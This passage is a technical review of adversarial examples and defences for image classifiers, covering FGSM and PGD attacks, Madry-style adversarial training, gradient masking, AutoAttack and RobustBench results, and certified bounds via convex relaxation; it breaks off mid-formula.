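# Adversarial training and certified robustness, from image classifiers to ranking models

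## Adversarial examples and what a security guarantee means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly then assigns it to an unrelated class. Models for speech recognition, malware detection and search ranking have the same weakness.

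Defences are either empirical or certified. Researchers measure the strength of an empirical defence by attacking it, but this does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. The main empirical defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on the most harmful changed inputs that an attack can find. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can succeed, and a certificate is such a proof for a single input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes certified defences as "provably robust to certain kinds of adversarial perturbations", so the guarantee does not extend to other kinds.

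### The first findings on images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. This method worked for every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and AlexNet labelled all the altered images shown in the paper as ostriches.

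The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Gaussian noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Images altered to fool one network can also fool another, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on each half of the MNIST training set. When they scaled up the changes made for one network to 0.1 per pixel, a network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of the images, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size.

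A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method uses the loss, the number that training minimizes and that rises as the model does worse on the correct label. The method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

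### Threat models and the size of a change

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do. The perturbation set contains every changed version of an input that the attacker may use. This set, together with what the attacker knows and wants, makes up the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) likewise divides threat models into capabilities, knowledge and goals.

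Attackers have different goals. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In malware detection, the only error of interest is a malicious program classified as harmless.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this information and may only be able to query the model a limited number of times or see its training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that is safe against white-box attackers is also safe against black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

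For images, researchers usually describe the perturbation set with a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, depicts the allowed region for an input with two coordinates as a square under an ℓ∞ limit and a circle under an ℓ2 limit. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under both norms, while shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 but an ℓ2 size of 2.8. The limit of 8/255, common in work on colour photographs, is an ℓ∞ limit that allows each colour value to move by up to eight of its 256 levels.

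The threat model also determines which attacks count as breaking a defence. Without a stated threat model, there is no definite claim to disprove. Suppose a defence is claimed to be safe against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Someone who fools it with a small ℓ∞ change whose ℓ2 length exceeds 1.5 has learned something useful about the model but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, has not broken the defence.

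### A case where attack and proof agree

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "7" if the total is positive and "3" if it is negative. Each weight is either 0.05 or -0.05, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. (For simplicity, this ignores the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1.) For one image of a 7, the total is 3, which looks safely above zero.

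The attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 784 changes lower it by 3.92. This total equals the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × 39.2. The score is now −0.92, and the classifier labels the image "3".

If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the small contributions would have cancelled, and the typical movement would have been about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. This gap between random noise and an attack widens with the number of pixels, because the worst-case movement grows in proportion to that number while the change to each pixel stays at 0.1.

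The same sum also proves that no allowed change can move the score by more than 3.92, because each pixel can contribute at most 0.005. An image with a score of 5 is therefore safe, but the attack above shows that an image with a score of 3 is not. That second image would be safe under a different threat model, with an ℓ2 limit of 1, because an attacker could then move the score by at most the Euclidean length of the weight vector, 0.05 × √784 = 1.4.

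Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption of one nearly linear neighbourhood. The arithmetic shows that a linear rule with many inputs is enough for adversarial examples to exist, but it does not establish why deep networks have them.

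### Where attack and proof come apart

Nobody can find the worst change to an input just by inspecting a deep network's weights. For networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, deciding exactly whether any allowed change alters the label is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Researchers therefore approximate the worst case from above and below.

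An attack produces one concrete change, and the loss at that change is a floor: the worst-case loss is at least that high. A certificate reasons about all allowed changes at once, usually by enlarging the set of possible outputs to one that is easier to handle, and gives a ceiling: the worst-case loss is at most that high. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation in a single line:

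loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified bound

For the linear classifier, the largest change that can be proved safe equals the smallest change that fools it, but for deep networks the two can be far apart. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports averages over 100 images for an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 units. Attacks succeeded with changes of about 0.13 per pixel, while the best proof covered changes only up to about 0.034. It remained unknown whether changes between those sizes could fool the network.

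A much older method, due to Szegedy and colleagues, gave a bound of only 0.0026 on the same network. It multiplies together bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change. In their 2013 paper, the bounds for AlexNet's eight layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. They note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, but "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear".

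It also matters whether training minimizes a lower or an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound, the loss that a particular attack achieves. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that this bound is lowest where the attack is weak, so training can drift towards models that defeat the attack but remain unsafe. Minimizing an upper bound avoids this problem, because a loose upper bound only makes the model look less robust than it is.

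Three percentages summarise a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly. Measured robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks researchers tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the result. The true robust accuracy, against every allowed change, lies between the last two. It is at least the certified accuracy, because no allowed attack can succeed on an input with a valid proof, and at most the measured robust accuracy, because any input that the classifier gets wrong under an attack is not robust.

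Melis and colleagues report all three for pairs of networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each pair, one network was trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the second learned from the first using a training objective that also lowers a certified bound.

| Training | ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
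|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| With certified bound | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| With certified bound | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros mean that the verifier, the program that looks for proofs, could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. They do not mean that attacks succeed. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anything up to 72.41%, while the other network's is between 65.08% and 68.39%. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, though nobody can prove it. Making the other network verifiable lowered its clean accuracy by more than nine points at the smaller perturbation limit and almost twenty at the larger one.

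Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, the certificates will cover only tiny perturbations.

### What goes into a guarantee

A security guarantee for a model consists of a threat model, a claim, and either a proof of the claim or an assumption that supports it. Much confusion in the field has come from mistaking proofs and assumptions for each other.

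Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, distinguish certificates from measured robust accuracy by what would refute each. A certificate guarantees that the label of one particular input stays the same under every allowed change, so a single counterexample refutes it. A robust accuracy of 72% means that 28% of the inputs fail under attack or were wrong from the start, so no single failure refutes it, but a better attack can undermine it by bringing the figure down. Any such figure is reliable only if the attacks tried came close to the worst case, and Carlini and colleagues found that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

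In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the word "guarantee" conditionally. If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed, which is true by definition. But their training makes the loss small only for the changes found by projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the gradient sign step. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Certificates have conditions too. Some hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, and Li and colleagues classify these separately from deterministic ones.

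An average can also hide inputs that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that seemed closest to a boundary between classes and replaced each label with the likeliest wrong one. After adversarial training, they attacked the images whose false label the network had learned, trying to restore the true label. At 8/255 they succeeded on 91.10% of these images, compared with 36.82% for a conventional attack on ordinary, correctly classified images. The comparison is not quite even, because restoring the label "cat" to a mislabelled cat is consistent with everything else the network has learned about cats, but it does show that a good average reveals little about the inputs nearest a class boundary.

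Some failures fall outside every guarantee of this type. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can differ from the original by far more than 8/255 at many pixels, so a certificate for that limit does not cover it. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the model's weights. Finally, a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy deals with this by counting only correct answers, but that requires a test set with known labels, which the model's owner does not have for the inputs the model receives in use.

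### Why the work began with images

Attacks on classifiers are older than adversarial images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace them to spam messages written to pass a filter, citing a 2004 reference. Images became the field's main testing ground largely because they make the problem easy to state. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, and these automatic attacks soon outperformed human attackers. Each image has one label, so an attack's success can be measured by counting the classifier's errors.

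Images also have a simple stand-in for "looks the same". An attack has to be limited to changes that preserve what the image shows, because a model that answers "dog" when a picture of a cat is replaced with a picture of a dog is correct. A small ℓp ball, meaning all inputs within a set distance of the original under norms such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞, is a rough version of that limit. Rando and colleagues call safety inside the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model that fails there will also fail against more realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues consider even this simplified problem largely unsolved, and a certified accuracy of 35.84% at 8/255 on ten classes of small photographs is consistent with that view.

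Much of the urgency came from fear of accidents. Mądry and colleagues open their paper with vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection. Carlini and colleagues doubt the popular example of a road sign altered to fool a self-driving car, because few real attackers would make money from it. They give a better reason to study the worst case, which applies even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. Spam filters are a more natural target than road signs for attackers who want money, and so are search rankings, because a higher position brings a page more visitors.

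## Madry et al.: training image classifiers on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training is almost as old as the term "adversarial example". Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images altered by their fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but multi-step attacks later defeated such networks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of training as a single optimisation problem that included the attacker, and they generated the training images with a much stronger attack. Most of the strongest empirical defences for images since then are variations on their method, which Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, call the gold standard.

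### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues put the worst allowed change inside that average:

minimize over θ: ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the perturbation set, here every change δ that moves no pixel by more than a limit ε. The inner maximization attacks a fixed network, and the outer minimization trains it. The attacker chooses δ in response to the finished weights θ, which makes this a white-box threat model. Min-max problems like this go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. The paper's contribution was evidence that gradient methods could make progress on such a problem for a deep network, even though the inner problem is non-concave and the outer problem is non-convex, so neither is guaranteed to be solved correctly.

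The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%.

### The algorithm

FGSM answers the inner problem in one step, with δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). This would be the exact worst change if the loss rose in a straight line across the whole perturbation set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on that assumption, because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

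next x = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has strayed beyond ε back to the edge of its allowed range. Training repeats a loop that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out in pseudocode:

1. Take a training image and add a random change from within the perturbation set.
2. Compute how the loss varies with each pixel, move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and project. Repeat this N times.
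3. Compute how the loss at the altered image varies with the weights, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.
4. Discard the altered image and go on to the next.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 levels out of 255, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two levels each. If a pixel starts five levels above its original value and darkening it raises the loss at every step, the first six steps move it to +3, +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. The seventh would move it to −9, so the projection sets it to −8. FGSM moves the pixel to −8 in one step, so the two attacks give it different values only if the gradient changes sign during the PGD steps.

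A wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images and 90.3% of unaltered ones, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of images that FGSM generates at this limit, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else.

### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The weight update treats the altered image as if it were fixed training data. This needs a justification, because the worst change depends on the weights, and once they move, some other change may be the worst. Mądry and colleagues take their justification from Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights, and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

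∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input, so training can ignore how δ* changes with θ.

Deep networks do not meet these conditions. ReLU and max-pooling units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues reasonably reply that these points have measure zero and that training will practically never land on one. A more serious problem is that the theorem needs the exact maximum, while PGD finds only a local one. They respond by shrinking the perturbation set to a region where the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem then applies to that region but guarantees nothing about the rest of the set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve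 the inner problem exactly.

Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that if an attack finds any exact maximum, stepping against the gradient there lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues published a counterexample in 2023. The corollary can fail when several changes to the input tie for worst, even in a network with a single weight w. Suppose the loss is 1 + w under change A and 1 − 2w under change B. At w = 0 both equal 1, so an exact attack may return either. If it returns A, the gradient is +1 and the update lowers w, say to −0.1. The loss under A falls to 0.9, but the loss under B rises to 1.2, which is the new worst-case loss. A smaller step would still raise the worst-case loss, but by less. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, which does not imply that moving the opposite way lowers it.

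Latorre and colleagues propose computing several adversarial examples for each image. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), they then look for the best weighted combination of the gradients, because making the model less sensitive to one example may make it more sensitive to others. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. But plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common design, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the PGD update is therefore mostly empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

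### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing much worse changes by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, so many quite different changes did nearly equal harm.

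This clustering is good evidence that more restarts of the same search would find little, but much weaker evidence about the true maximum. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its perturbation set has 2^3072 corners, and 100,000 restarts is only about 2^17. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist and argue only that gradient methods have trouble finding them. Even with the clustering, restarts can still matter near a class boundary, where a small rise in loss can flip the predicted label. On MNIST, going from one to 20 starting points lowered measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

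### Results and network size

In the 2017 experiments, each pixel could change by at most 0.3 for the main MNIST network and 8/255 for the main CIFAR-10 network, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
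| Under PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Under the strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

PGD was the strongest attack on both datasets, with 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The same 20-step attack reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.5%. The defended CIFAR-10 network was at least 64.2% accurate against black-box attackers, who built their altered images on a different network.

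The strong MNIST result is partly due to the dataset. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, setting every pixel below a certain brightness to zero. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than ε, the attacker cannot change the layer's output by altering it. This works well for digits that are nearly all black or white, but it has no obvious counterpart for colour photographs. Thresholding also does not fully explain the robustness, because when they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

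Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points and still cut through the small boxes of allowed changes around them, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary. Under PGD training, the smallest MNIST networks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, recovering much of what adversarial training had lost, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

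### The "security guarantee", premise by premise

Mądry and colleagues write in their abstract that their methods specify "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". "Specify" is accurate because the training objective defines what a guarantee would require, but whether a trained network has one depends on several further premises.

A small enough worst-case loss rules out successful attacks. If the loss on an image stays below 0.69 for every allowed change, the correct label always gets more than half the probability, so no allowed attack can succeed. The training objective controls only the average worst-case loss, ρ, but this average still limits the share of images that are vulnerable. Every image that an attacker can get misclassified has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so the vulnerable share is at most ρ/0.69. If the true value of ρ were 0.07, attackers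 could succeed on at most about 10% of images, though the bound doesn't identify which ones.

The loss also has to be small, and on CIFAR-10 it was not. The network misclassified 54.2% of test images under 20-step PGD, so the average loss was at least 0.37. Mądry and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The MNIST result comes much closer to meeting this condition.

Even a tiny measured loss would not guarantee robustness, because the ρ/0.69 argument requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss and PGD gives only a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will do little better than PGD. They compare this focus on gradient-based attacks to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time. A limit on computing time applies whatever method the attacker chooses, but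 a real attacker can use methods that don't rely on gradients, which weakens the comparison.

The perturbation set is also an assumption. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's limit slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against attacks bounded in a different norm.

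### Gradient masking and the attacks of 2018

A defence can score well against PGD even though adversarial examples still exist, by denying the attacker a useful gradient. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

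The attacks were simple. Some defences clean up the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the operation as normal but compute the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it runs a long internal loop that makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can use a change of variables to avoid the loop.

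Adversarial training still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. They concluded that the method does not mask gradients. The only other defence they examined that did not mask gradients was a variant of adversarial training, which kept 15% accuracy at about half that limit.

They also list five warning signs of masking, including one-step attacks beating PGD, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and attacks sometimes failing even with no limit on the size of the change. The 2017 results show none of these signs, but that does not prove there is no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases of masking.

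### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes of error in the usual way of running PGD. The fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre loss however many steps it takes. The cross-entropy loss can also cause failures, because its gradient rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant produces that confidence without changing any predicted label. A 2019 model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but only 41.16% against one that used a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores.

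That replacement loss, in its basic form, takes the gap between the score z of the correct label y and the best wrong score, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

loss = −(z_y − best wrong z) / (highest z − third-highest z)

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio loss, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients.

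AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. That of the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their MNIST model, which has a clean accuracy of 98.53%, fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Several defences that had claimed to surpass the 2017 model were considerably less robust than it was.

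Mądry and colleagues had expected attacks that don't use gradients to be weaker than PGD. On MNIST, however, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while each of the two improved PGD attacks left it at 90.57%. The difference is slight, since the original PGD attack with 20 restarts had already lowered accuracy to 89.3%, but MNIST was the dataset where the conjecture had looked safest.

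AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that generally excludes defences that use randomness or an internal optimisation loop. Because designers may adapt their defences to AutoAttack, deliberately or not, RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each defence. For example, MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operation. RobustBench used the lower figure, which placed MeanSparse second in April 2026.

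### Training time and two kinds of overfitting

Each attack step requires a gradient computation, so training with N steps takes about N times as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues put the original CIFAR-10 run at about 80 hours. In January 2020 they trained a network in six minutes that reached 45% accuracy under PGD attacks with the same perturbation limit of 8/255.

Much of the saving came from two techniques unrelated to adversarial examples, lower-precision arithmetic and a faster schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. With both, PGD training took 69 minutes, though on a different network from the 2017 one. Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step from a random start reduced this to about 12 minutes. One-step training reached 46.06% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.69% for PGD training with the same speed-ups, although the abstract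 describes one-step training as equally effective.

One-step training is also fragile. Without the random start, the network had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD, and doubling the step size from 8/255 to 16/255 caused the same collapse even with the random start. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust only to the attack it trains on. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger perturbation limits. It attributes the benefit of a random start to perturbations that are shorter on average, rather than more varied, because FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances.

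A network trained with full PGD can overfit to the training images rather than to the attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the share of test images misclassified under a ten-step PGD attack. This share fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the share rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, long training rarely does much harm.

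The remedy is to stop training early. Early stopping alone allowed the 2017 method to match the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a 2019 method that many had considered a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping could have matched the gains of nearly all recent variants. Their own best figures are slightly optimistic because they chose the stopping point using test performance. They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering or blending the training images. None clearly improved on early stopping except training on additional unlabelled images, which sometimes produced a better network, though results varied widely from one stage of training to the next.

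Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to a flaw in the min-max objective, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. The AutoAttack results lend this view some support, since the perturbation that raises cross-entropy most does not always change the predicted label.

### More data, more compute and the limit at 8/255

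The largest gains since then have come from scale. These are AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein measured the first three in 2020, and the last two date from 2024.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues, one-step training | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
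| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 million weights | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest model | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last two models come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce up to 300 million more. They trained networks of between 6 and 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images it reads

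loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The exponents were similar enough that N and D should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard the previous best model was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute on more images, beat it by about one point.

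Training the largest model to sort tiny images into ten classes took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, a few per cent of the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times more. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures. The 10^30 figure is unreliable because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were wrong by a very large factor.

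The top results have hardly changed since. RobustBench still ranked their 73.71% first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the same ranking in June. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) checked all 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found none published after 2024, so the best results available in 2025 and 2026 were still those from 2024. (Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, because that comparison uses only AutoAttack figures.) On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's leader in April 2026 was a 2023 model with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

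Some of the remaining errors may come from the altered images rather than the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images that defeated their best model and showed them to three members of their own team and to the AI model GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the full set is 90.46%, close to the level at which the formula flattens out. Three raters from the team that built the model are a small sample, and the close match could be partly luck. But the invalid images point to a flaw in the perturbation set. When the attack targets a robust network, a limit of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what the picture shows,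 and a model whose answer changes accordingly is marked wrong. Removing the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

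## Wong and Kolter and interval bounds: proving that no small change alters the output

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. It is hard to find an upper bound that is valid, reasonably tight, and fast enough to compute at every training step.

Most methods build this bound from margins. A network gives every class a score, and its margin over a wrong class j is the score of the correct class minus the score of j. Suppose a calculation proves that this margin stays at or above m_j for every allowed change. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins, so

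worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + sum over wrong classes j of exp(−m_j))

With two classes, the loss is at most 0.13 if the guaranteed margin is 2, and at most 1.31 if it is −1. If every guaranteed margin m_j is positive, the calculation certifies that no allowed change to that image alters the predicted class. Gradient descent can minimize the upper bound on the loss, which pushes the network towards weights whose robustness the calculation can prove.

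Two groups published methods of this kind within a few months of each other. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, handled networks with one hidden layer using a semidefinite relaxation, an easier optimisation problem over matrices. On MNIST they proved that no attack moving each pixel by at most 0.1 could cause more than 35% error. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handled deeper networks with convolutional layers and lowered that figure to 5.82%. Much of the improvement probably came from the better architecture. On the small networks that both methods could handle, Wong and Kolter's method had lower certified error but higher error on unaltered digits.

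### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

The scores a network gives to all the allowed versions of an image form a set too irregular to search. Wong and Kolter enclose this set in a larger convex one, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If every point in the larger set gives the original label, no allowed change to the image can alter that label.

The irregularity comes entirely from the ReLU units, because the other layers are linear. Suppose a unit's input x always lies between ℓ and u. If both bounds are positive, the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and its graph bends at zero. The relaxation then allows the output z to be anywhere in a triangle around the graph:

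z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

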